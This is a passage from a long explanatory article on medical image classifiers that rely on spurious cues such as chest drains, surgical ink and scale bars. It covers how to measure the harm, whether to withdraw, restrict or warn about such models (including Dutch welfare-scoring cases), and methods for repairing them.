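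| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUROC of 0.87 matched the published results for this kind of detector and did not reveal a problem. But the detector was worst at finding patients with an untreated collapsed lung, which can be fatal, whereas a treated one is usually harmless. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model based on the overall figure.

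In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 have a drain and 20 do not. A detector that finds 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 has an overall sensitivity of 86%, but its sensitivity is only 50% for the patients without a drain, whose treatment depends on the result.

Collapse size might explain the gap, because doctors may leave small collapses without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) largely controlled for size by looking only at the smallest quarter of collapses. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. They kept each network fixed and trained only a final layer to detect collapsed lungs.

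MedImageInsight, one of the networks, had an overall AUROC of 0.958. Among the small collapses, it flagged 96.7% of those with a drain. On films without a drain, none of the eight networks did better than guessing. When the researchers retrained the whole network, sensitivity on small collapses without a drain reached 72.0% for MedImageInsight and 58.6% for Ark+, the best network overall. Collapses with and without a drain may still differ somewhat in size within the smallest quarter, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

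Drains also cause false alarms. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a detector's estimated probability of a collapsed lung was consistently higher on films with a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. The formula covers these false alarms, which probably do less harm than the missed cases because staff caring for a patient with a drain already know about the lung.

Finding the patients for whom a model does worse than its average requires dividing patients into groups, but the records may not identify the relevant group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically. They sorted films of collapsed lungs into clusters by the activity inside the network and compared the clusters' error rates. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the films had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. That difference would have pointed a reviewer to the drains,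 but the same method did not separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

A model can do worse on a subgroup without relying on a spurious cue. The same researchers examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994 and found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, because those are harder to see. Whatever the cause, the estimate of harm should include the model's sensitivity among patients whose treatment would change if the model were right. For collapsed lungs, those are mainly the patients without a drain.

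### A cue that keeps predicting at the same hospital

A hospital might object that all this is irrelevant if the cue works there. If chest drains and collapsed lungs occurred together last year and still do this year, a model that uses the drains will be right more often than one that doesn't.

This is partly right, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) helps explain why. A model is calibrated if, for example, 75% of the cases to which it gives a 75% probability of disease have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately for patients with and without a cue. In the paper's training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the films with a collapsed lung and 25% of the films without one. If the two classes are equally large, 75% of the films with a drain show a collapse, as do 25% of the films without a drain. A model that can detect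 nothing in the lungs should then give a collapse a probability of 75% if there is a drain and 25% if there isn't. These probabilities are correct as long as the proportions stay the same.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) accept a version of the objection in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They write that a model acting fully on its own can benefit from using facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, and that nobody then needs to know it is using them. That seems right if the proportions are stable, nobody combines the output with other evidence, and a mistake does about as much harm whether or not the patient has the cue. With chest drains, the harm is very unequal, so the objection fails even if nothing at the hospital changes.

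The proportions can also change while the model stays at the same site. If a clinic starts marking every mole before photographing it, ink no longer helps distinguish suspicious moles from others, and the model begins raising false alarms that day. A new scanner or a different rule about who gets a portable X-ray could have the same effect on other models.

Kina and Petersen measured how far performance can fall. An ordinary detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on test films where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and 0.226 on films where it didn't. On the mismatched films, the detector usually ranked a patient with a drain and no collapse above a patient with an untreated collapse. The test set had only 100 films, and although every hospital sees some misleading films, none would see only those. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 26% of the films with a collapsed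 lung had no drain, and 11% of the films without a collapse had one.

Most medical models advise a doctor rather than act alone, and a doctor who can also see the cue may count it twice. Suppose again that half of all films show a collapse but 75% of those with a drain do. A doctor who sees a drain should put the odds at 3 to 1. If the model also outputs 75%, purely because of the drain, a doctor who treats this as independent evidence will multiply the odds by three again and arrive at 9 to 1, or 90%, when the true probability is still 75%. Surgical ink is an even clearer case, since a doctor may mark a mole as suspicious and then take the model's response to the ink as a second opinion.

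Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting with hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. A statistical model that used only facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, such as a recent fall or the scanner, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when they added the image network's score as if it were independent evidence, and to 0.91 when one model learned how the two kinds of evidence overlap. The double-counted score therefore still improved predictions, but by less than it could have. The simulation involved no real doctors, and because AUROC measures only ranking, it can't show whether double counting would make people overconfident.

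A model can also be accurate without giving the doctor new information. Badgeley and colleagues tested for this by comparing films that showed a fracture with films from patients who had none, matching the patients more closely each time. The network's AUROC was 0.77 when they picked the second film at random, and 0.76 when they matched patients by age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they matched hospital procedures as well, it was 0.52, with a confidence interval that included 0.5 (chance), which suggests that the network had been useful only for information already in the patient's file.

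Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, did something similar with the notes from patients' earlier hospital stays. A program given only those notes could predict whether a later X-ray would show a collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.712. An image model reached 0.879 on the ordinary test X-rays. When the researchers paired each positive X-ray with a negative one whose notes suggested the same risk, the image model's AUROC fell to 0.722. Performance also fell on all 12 other findings they tested.

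This is weaker evidence of a spurious cue than it looks, because patients whose history suggests a disease they don't have may have lungs that are harder to read. Wang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. When they instead reweighted all the films so that the history no longer predicted the finding, the decline was smaller and was statistically significant for only six of the 13 findings.

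A hospital that believes its model's cue is harmless can run the same kind of test on its own patients, matching them on what the doctor already knows. Some models pass, including a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated their test on it, with fewer facts to match on, its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Its developers had first trained another network to find the hip joint and crop the X-ray to it, and they had more fractures to train on.

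## Deciding whether to withdraw the model, restrict it or warn its users

Once investigators have confirmed that a model uses a spurious cue and have estimated the harm, someone has to decide whether people may keep using it. Withdrawing the model ends the harm from the cue but also any benefit the model provided. A warning preserves that benefit but protects only the patients of users who read and follow it.

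### Withholding a model before anyone uses it

The pneumonia team of the mid-1990s gave up accuracy when it dropped its neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset, the network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, with 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

Both figures may overstate what patients lost. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthmatics in the test set also tended to go to intensive care and die less often. A model therefore gets a higher AUROC if it treats asthma as protective than if it is corrected to treat asthma as dangerous. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths among patients whom hospitals had already treated, but the project's aim was to identify who would be in danger without a hospital bed. It is unknown how much of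 the network's lead came from such patterns.

The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight. They could have corrected the network for asthma too, by retraining it without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't have corrected similar patterns that they couldn't see. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending these women home.

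Later work suggests the worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the second dataset. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts, so a person can inspect every part of it. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get care earlier and get more of it. In the talk abstract published by AAAS, Caruana writes that the old network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody inspected the old network to confirm it.

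There is a real case against the decision. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so a low-risk patient is often safer at home. A less accurate model sends more of these patients to hospital and more high-risk patients home. This harm is easy to ignore because nobody can identify the patients who suffer it. Caution was clearly right on the second dataset, because the team gave up so little accuracy. The choice was much closer on the first, where the gap was 0.09, and depended on how many other dangerous patterns the team expected to find.

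Withholding an opaque model sacrifices less when a good readable one can replace it. On the second dataset, the modern additive model had an AUROC of 0.857, close to the old network's level. It outperformed logistic regression, which had 0.843, and slightly outperformed two opaque methods. The team would probably not face the same choice today, at least with a table of 46 facts about each patient. The developers of an image classifier still would, because a picture isn't a short list of facts whose effects a person can read one by one.

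### Withdrawing a model: two Dutch welfare scores

A model is harder to stop once people use it, but two Dutch cities have stopped models that scored people on welfare for possible fraud or error. Both cases concern bias and proxies more than a single spurious cue, but the problem is similar because an input such as speaking poor Dutch can predict the outcomes of past investigations without being evidence that anyone has cheated.

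In 2017, Rotterdam introduced its model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. In *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), the city's independent Court of Audit warned that inputs such as language skills could lead to biased results. Rotterdam paused the model the same year. Burgess, Schot and Geiger (2023), in *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life*, attribute the pause to a critical outside review of the model's ethics. The criticism came before the pause and probably caused it.

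The best-known analysis of the model is *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The journalists obtained the model, which used 315 inputs, and the data behind it. They changed characteristics of invented people and compared the scores, which amounts to an insertion test. Being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. This was much stronger evidence than a warning about the choice of inputs, but it appeared about two years after the city had stopped using the model, so it can't have caused that decision.

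Rotterdam could act on weaker evidence because officials could still choose people to investigate at random or by hand, although selection by hand can be biased too. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert can likewise rely on its staff to spot the condition. Stopping the model was much less help to the people Rotterdam had already investigated, because it didn't undo those investigations.

Amsterdam took more measurements before deciding what to do with Smart Check, a model it had built to flag welfare applications for closer review (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*). The model used 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and age. Officials could read what it had learned because it was an explainable boosting machine, closely related to the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data.

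The first version left out nationality but still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, because other inputs can carry some of the same information. The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In the city's tests, this largely removed the gap.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

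Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check because the city's own measurements showed that the model was biased and no better than the caseworkers. The decision was easy because the model had no benefit to weigh against the harm. The case doesn't show that bias alone would have been enough. If Smart Check had found far more errors than the caseworkers did, the city would have had to decide how much unfairness to accept in return. The pilot was still a good way to reach a decision, because it exposed only a limited number of applicants to a model that had passed its earlier tests.

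### Restricting a model to certain uses or images

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, uses the pneumonia model to show that a model can be wrong for one purpose and right for another. The model's low estimate of deaths among asthmatics is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many will die under the care they normally receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without that care. The insurer could therefore use the model unchanged, but it would need repair before a doctor used it.

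Restricting the input is more common. Moleanalyzer pro, the skin-cancer classifier that wrongly flagged far more benign moles when they had surgical ink around them, stayed on the market. In the English manual for version 6.1, FotoFinder (2024) tells doctors not to use the classifier's score for a mole with "contaminations or markings" within 30 mm. The manual's only example is a tattoo.

The rule is at least two and a half years older than that manual. FotoFinder (2021) put it in the manual for the handyscope pro app, which runs on a phone with a lens attached and gets its scores from Moleanalyzer pro's algorithms. That version rules out foreign bodies and markings within a radius of 30 mm, including "paint markings of any kind". This plainly covers a surgeon's ink, but a doctor who reads only about tattoos could easily miss that the rule covers ink. FotoFinder (2025) repeats the later wording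 in a newer manual for the app.

FotoFinder's warning about scale bars depends on the language of the manual. In the German manual of June 2024, FotoFinder (2024) warns that scale bars in the pictures can reduce the network's accuracy. The Spanish manual (FotoFinder, 2024) and the Norwegian short guide (FotoFinder, 2024) have the same sentence. The English manual, also from June 2024, does not include it in its list of contraindications.

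| Manual | Date | Markings within 30 mm | Scale bars in the contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| FotoFinder, handyscope pro, English | October 2021 | Ruled out, with tattoos and paint as examples | No |
| FotoFinder, Moleanalyzer pro, English | June 2024 | Ruled out, with tattoos as an example | No |
| FotoFinder, Moleanalyzer pro, German | June 2024 | Ruled out, with tattoos as an example | Yes |
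| FotoFinder, Moleanalyzer pro, Spanish | June 2024 | Ruled out, with tattoos as an example | Yes |
| FotoFinder, Moleanalyzer pro, Norwegian short guide | June 2024, copyright 2025 | Ruled out, with tattoos as an example | Yes |
| FotoFinder, handyscope pro, English | February 2025 | Ruled out, with tattoos as an example | No |

The omission matters because the English manual also describes a lens that puts a scale in the picture. The lens has a glass tube marked with lines, the long ones 1 mm apart, and FotoFinder explains how to use them to calibrate the software's measurements. It advises treating the score "with reservations" on pictures that a user has calibrated by hand, but doesn't connect this advice to the scale. In the Heidelberg study, four of six scale bars greatly reduced the classifier's specificity and two had little effect. The manual gives no result for the scale in the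 glass tube, so a doctor can't tell whether its effect would be large or small.

Even the German sentence is mild. It states that a scale bar "can" reduce accuracy, but it doesn't forbid scale bars or explain that they mostly cause false alarms. A doctor who reads it is unlikely to guess that one bar made the classifier flag every benign mole in the test.

The Heidelberg dermatologists' studies may have prompted these warnings, but the manuals don't give a reason for either one. The dates fit, since the ink study came out in 2019 and the scale-bar study in January 2021. However, the 30 mm rule may be older than the ink study, and manuals from 2021 onwards can't show whether it is. Other companies that weren't the subject of these studies have similar rules. Skinive, which makes a skin-analysis app, tells users not to scan a lesion surrounded by "foreign objects (e.g., tattoos, creams, hair)".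 Ordinary caution could therefore explain the rule about markings. The scale-bar warning is probably linked to the Heidelberg study, because hardly anyone would suspect a ruler without a test like that one, but the documents don't prove it.

The 30 mm rule is written as a restriction, but it works like a warning. FotoFinder's list of "foreseeable misuse" includes a doctor requesting a score for a picture with body hair or a visible tattoo. There would be little reason to list this if the software reliably refused such pictures. A stricter design would check for markings first and withhold the score if it found any. That would add a second program with its own errors, but the rule would no longer depend on a busy doctor remembering it.

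A restriction does the most harm when patients can't change the feature it excludes. Staff can photograph a mole before they draw on the skin, so a rule against ink excludes no one, but a patient can't remove a tattoo for the appointment. FotoFinder also tells doctors not to use the score on patients with skin type IV or higher on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for the palest skin to VI for the darkest, because it has not assessed the classifier's performance on them. This is more honest than letting doctors assume that the classifier works equally well for everyone. But it leaves these patients without the tool and gives the company less reason to hurry with the missing test.

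Doctors who accidentally break the rule about ink are unlikely to find out from the score. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues photographed 385 skin lesions repeatedly and ran all 2,744 pictures through Moleanalyzer pro. Pictures of the same lesion differed only in ordinary ways, such as rotation and zoom. The classifier's answer changed between benign and malignant in 7.5% of repeat pictures. This is good reliability overall, and ink has a much larger effect, but a doctor with one surprising score can't tell whether ink or the camera's rotation caused it. Zimmermann and colleagues advise using such classifiers only to support a doctor's decision.

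### Warning users with a heatmap

A manual warns every user in advance, usually long before a difficult case comes up. FotoFinder also offers a heatmap that a doctor can open beside the score. On its *Moleanalyzer pro* product page, the company presents the heatmap as a way to see whether artifacts may have influenced the result. If this works, it is better than a rule, because the warning appears on the affected picture and doctors can keep using the classifier on the rest.

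Heatmaps may help users notice a spurious cue. In the ink study, the dermatologists' own heatmaps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. But the product's heatmap is available only with the online version, so a clinic that runs the classifier on its own computers has to rely on the manual. Heatmaps can also wrongly suggest a spurious cue. Clark and colleagues found that they highlighted watermarks that had not predicted the label in training.

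Even an accurate heatmap helps only if the doctor understands it and overrules the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the participants came from 13 American states, and each saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a likely cause.

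Six of the nine cases came with a model's predictions, some from an ordinary model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Age was a spurious cue in the strict sense, because the biased model responded to it whatever the X-ray showed. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the problem.

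The accuracies in the table follow from the published baseline and changes.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been less accurate than with no model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that explanation tools still need a lot of work before clinicians can understand them.

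These results also suggest that a model can be right for most patients and still make its users less accurate overall, because the biased model lowered accuracy far more than the ordinary model raised it. Suppose a spurious cue misleads a model in some share of patients, and the model behaves like the ordinary one in the rest. Without heatmaps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 cancel out when the cue misleads the model in about 20% of patients. Above that share, clinicians would do better with no model. With heatmaps, the break-even point rises to about 33%, although much of that rise depends on the difference that may be due to chance. The participants were answering a survey rather than treating patients, and real cues vary in strength, so a hospital shouldn't treat either figure as a threshold for withdrawal.

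Other evidence on heatmaps is consistent with this, though it doesn't repeat the experiment with a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps from Grad-CAM as easy to understand and trustworthy. Together, these results are a little worrying, because a heatmap that clinicians trust but that doesn't improve their diagnoses could make them less careful with a faulty model.

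Different explanations may work better. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation. Edited images that showed how a picture would have to change for the model to give another answer produced the most understanding and trust. But the participants were not medical experts, and the experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, not whether people caught the model's mistakes. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, people turned against a faulty dog-breed classifier only when they had been told about possible spurious cues and also saw how much it depended on named concepts. A plain sentence such as "this score may be too high because there is ink in the picture" would come closer to giving people that information than a patch of red, and it would be easy to test.

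### When a warning is enough

In the hypothetical clinic from the ink example, warning staff to photograph moles before marking them could reduce the 69 extra false alarms per 1,000 moles. If staff do this for 80% of the moles they mark, about 14 extra false alarms remain. If they do it for only half, about 35 remain. The warning requires only a change in routine, and the classifier keeps whatever value it had. Withdrawing it over ink alone would be excessive unless the clinic had tried the warning and found that people ignored it.

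If the clinic's camera adds the worst of the six scale bars to every picture, the classifier would flag all 900 benign moles along with nearly all the melanomas, so its alarms would not help the doctor tell them apart. Warning the doctor to interpret the score with care would not fix this. The clinic has to switch off the scale bar or stop using the classifier until it can. It would lose almost nothing by stopping, because the classifier is of no use in that state.

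A warning is enough when users can recognise the cue, can easily keep it out of the input and can be relied on to do so. It also helps if a mistake does limited damage and someone counts how often mistakes happen. The manuals don't include instructions for clinics to keep this count, and without it neither the company nor the clinic can know whether the 30 mm rule works.

Chest drains fail almost every part of this test. Staff can't remove a drain for an X-ray, and the most dangerous errors concern patients who don't have one. If a hospital restricted the detector to patients with a drain, it would cover only people already diagnosed with a collapsed lung. Restricting it to patients without a drain would leave only the X-rays on which it does worst. The hospital could warn doctors not to trust a negative result when there is no drain, but those are the results it wants a detector for. The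 hospital would therefore have to switch the detector off or find someone who can repair it.

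## Repairing the model

A good repair stops a model from relying on a spurious cue without making it worse at its task. An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers that each produce a list of numbers, called activations. A last layer then combines the final list into a score. To repair a classifier, developers can change the picture, the training data, the quantity that training minimises or the finished network.

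Many repairs need cue labels, which record whether each training image contains the cue. For a detector of collapsed lungs, labels for chest drains would divide the X-rays into four groups: a collapse with a drain, a collapse without one, a drain without a collapse, and neither. The cue gives the wrong answer on X-rays that show only a collapse or only a drain. A network can learn from these X-rays to tell a drain from a collapse, but training sets usually contain few of them.

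### Labelling the cue

Large image collections rarely come with cue labels, and adding them by hand takes a long time. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use the network itself to speed this up:

1. A person picks out a few images with the cue, for instance by looking through clusters of similar heatmaps.
2. A simple classifier learns to separate these images from others by their activations. This gives a direction in the space of activations that points towards the cue.
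3. A program ranks the remaining images by how far their activations lie along that direction.
4. The person checks the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the program fits the direction again.

The cycle of fitting, ranking and checking repeats until the labels stop changing. On chest X-rays already labeled for pacemakers, a direction from a late layer ranked films with a pacemaker above the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, while a direction from an early layer of the same network reached only 0.70. Some top-ranked films labeled "no pacemaker" did show one, which the original annotators had missed.

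Labelling is harder when counterexamples are rare. Delzer and Bender tried to label cues by clustering heatmaps in nine small datasets, most of which had only ten images in the rarest group. They got usable labels for five of the nine and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In a set of face pictures, their method put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there.

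### Changing the input

The simplest repair is to crop or mask the cue before the image reaches the model. This requires knowing where the cue is, but not access to the network, and it works best when the cue lies beside the object of interest. In the Heidelberg study, cropping out surgical ink more than restored the skin-cancer classifier's specificity.

A mask can become a cue. If a program blacks out only chest drains, the model can still infer from the black strip that there was a drain. Cropping every picture identically avoids this, but it doesn't help when a drain crosses the lung, because cropping out the drain also removes part of the lung. Cropping also can't remove cues such as brightness and blur, which aren't confined to one part of the picture.

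Software can draw masks automatically from heatmaps, but these masks may not match what a person would mark. Pahde and colleagues added a dark circular border to skin pictures, like the view through a microscope, and trained networks that came to rely on it. The networks responded mainly to the edge of the circle, so the automatic masks missed most of the dark area.

Cropping can also leave other cues in the picture, which is probably why removing the text markers did not help the COVID-19 detectors.

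### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to collect more counterexamples. If that is impossible, developers can rebalance the data by showing the network the existing ones more often. Suppose a training set has 4,900 films of collapsed lungs with a drain and 100 without. If the network sees each of the 100 films 49 times as often as each of the others, half the collapsed lungs it sees have a drain. Balancing the healthy lungs to the same split makes the drain useless as a predictor. Rebalancing requires retraining and labels that record which films contain the cue, and it fails when the rare group is so small that the network memorises it.

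Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, leaves the data as they are but changes which errors count. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. Group DRO minimises the loss in whichever group the model handles worst:

**min over θ of [ max over g of E( ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g ) ]**

Here θ stands for the network's weights (the numbers it learns), g for one of the four groups, and ℓ for the loss on an image x whose correct answer is y. E is the average over the images in group g.

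For example, suppose the drain predicts the correct label on 98% of films. A network that relies on the drain has a loss of 0.05 on those films and 3 on the other 2%, so its average loss is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 3, or about 0.11. Another network uses the lungs and has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Ordinary training favors the first network because its average loss is lower. Group DRO compares the losses in each network's worst group, which are 3 and 0.3, so it favors the network that uses the lungs.

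The version that Delzer and Bender used trains on all groups at once but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. It requires cue labels for every training and validation image. It can still fail if a large network memorises the few counterexamples, because their training loss then falls close to zero without the network improving on new ones. Developers therefore stop training early and penalise large network weights.

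A newer approach is to generate the counterexamples that the training data lacks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator changes each training picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer. A teacher, ideally an expert, then compares the two pictures and decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier responded to something irrelevant, so the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. For example, if the generator drew a drain beside a healthy lung and the classifier then reported a collapse, a radiologist would reject that answer, and the altered picture would join the training data still labelled healthy.

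This method needs no cue labels and can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples. But it requires a good generator and a teacher who can judge thousands of pictures. In most of their experiments, Bender and colleagues used a teacher network that they had trained on data without the spurious correlation. A vendor with such data could train its product on them directly. The researchers also tried a human teacher on a simple synthetic task, and the classifier improved, though less than with the network. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

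The choice of generator matters just as much. On images of breast-cancer tissue, the classifier's average accuracy across the four groups rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator, but stayed the same or fell with three others.

### Penalising reliance during training

Developers can also add a penalty to the loss, so that the network has to do well on the task while ignoring the cue:

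**total loss = task loss + λ × penalty**

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the network also loses valid information.

One penalty, known as "right for the right reasons", uses a mask m that equals 1 on the pixels of the cue and 0 elsewhere:

**penalty = Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂ log f(x) / ∂xᵢ)²**

The derivative measures how much the output f(x) would change if pixel i changed slightly. Training therefore penalizes the network for being sensitive to the marked region. Someone has to mark the cue on the training images, so the method can't handle a cue that has no specific location in the image.

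A related method penalises sensitivity to a direction v in the activations h instead:

**penalty = (v · ∇f(h))²**

The gradient ∇f(h) measures how the output responds to each activation, so the penalty is zero if moving along v doesn't affect the answer. This method needs only a yes-or-no cue label for each image and works for cues like brightness as well as objects. If v is inaccurate, though, the penalty applies to the wrong direction. Pahde and colleagues found that this method was the best repair overall for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three medical datasets with planted cues.

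Feature disentanglement is meant to keep information about the cue out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. It splits the final activations into z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the cue, and adds a training penalty for dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared penalties based on three measures of dependence with rebalancing and with adversarial training. Adversarial training trains the network to produce activations from which a second classifier can't predict the cue.

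The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans. The spurious cue was the patient's sex for the X-rays and an artificial filter for the eye scans. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images and contradicted it in 95% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives results for that test, except for the accuracy in identifying sex, which comes from a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

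| Training method | AUROC, fluid | AUROC, drusen | Accuracy of reading sex from z₁ | Training time on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 minutes |
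| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 minutes |

(Adversarial training doesn't split the activations, so its figure for sex refers to all of them.)

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The network trained with rebalancing still encoded the patient's sex to some extent, but removing almost all of that information improved the AUROC by only 0.01. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a network can encode a factor without relying on it. Removing the information helped more on the eye scans, where the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.98.

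Minimizing distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, barely helped on the X-rays without rebalancing. This is probably because sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of the training images, so z₁ and z₂ could not be both accurate and independent. Rebalancing removes that conflict. Minimizing mutual information, another such measure, worked well without rebalancing but made training take far longer.

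The gains also depended on how often the cue matched the diagnosis in the training images. On the eye scans, the repairs made a clear difference only when the cue matched in about 90% or more of the images. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70 to 85%.

### Editing a trained model

Retraining a whole network can be expensive, and the developer may no longer have all the data. In deep feature reweighting, the developer freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, using equal numbers of images from the four groups. The method assumes that the network has learned to recognise the disease but gives the cue too much weight in the final score.

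This takes little time, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, that meant eight images per group. They had no spare images, so they reused some from the original training. The network usually classified all of these correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. The method works better with new images or larger groups.

Projection removes the cue's direction from the activations, often without any retraining. The developer can estimate the direction by subtracting the average activations of images without the cue from the average for images with it. All these images should have the same diagnosis, or the direction will partly represent the disease. After scaling the direction to a vector v of length 1, the developer inserts a step into the network that replaces the activations h with

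**h′ = h − (v · h)v**

Suppose a network has two activations, h = (2, 1), and the cue direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the cue in h is v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new activations contain none of the cue, since v · h′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

But suppose the first activation represents a real sign of disease. It has fallen from 2 to 0.8 because the cue's direction overlaps with it. Researchers call this loss collateral damage. If v had been (0, 1), the result would have been (2, 0), leaving the sign of disease unchanged.

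Setting the component along v to zero may also give the later layers an unusual input. Delzer and Bender therefore add back (v · z)v, where z is the average activation for images without the cue. In the example, if v · z is 0.5, the result is (1.1, −0.2).

Pahde and colleagues measured the damage on ResNet-50 networks. They planted a cue in 10% or 20% of one class's training images, then tested each network on clean images and on images that all had the cue. They also tried a "reactive" version that edits the activations only when the image seems to contain the cue. The table shows accuracy.

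| Task and planted cue | Clean, no repair | Clean, projection | Clean, reactive | With cue, no repair | With cue, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, dark circle | 87% | 82% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 83% | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Enlarged heart, brightness | 81% | 72% | 81% | 42% | 76% |

Ordinary projection lowered accuracy on clean images in all three tasks. The reactive version avoided this but recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the skin images. Projection can remove a bad strategy, but the network doesn't learn a better one without retraining.

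Readable models are much easier to edit. In an additive model like the one that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia patients, the terms for the separate facts add up to the log odds of death:

**log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …**

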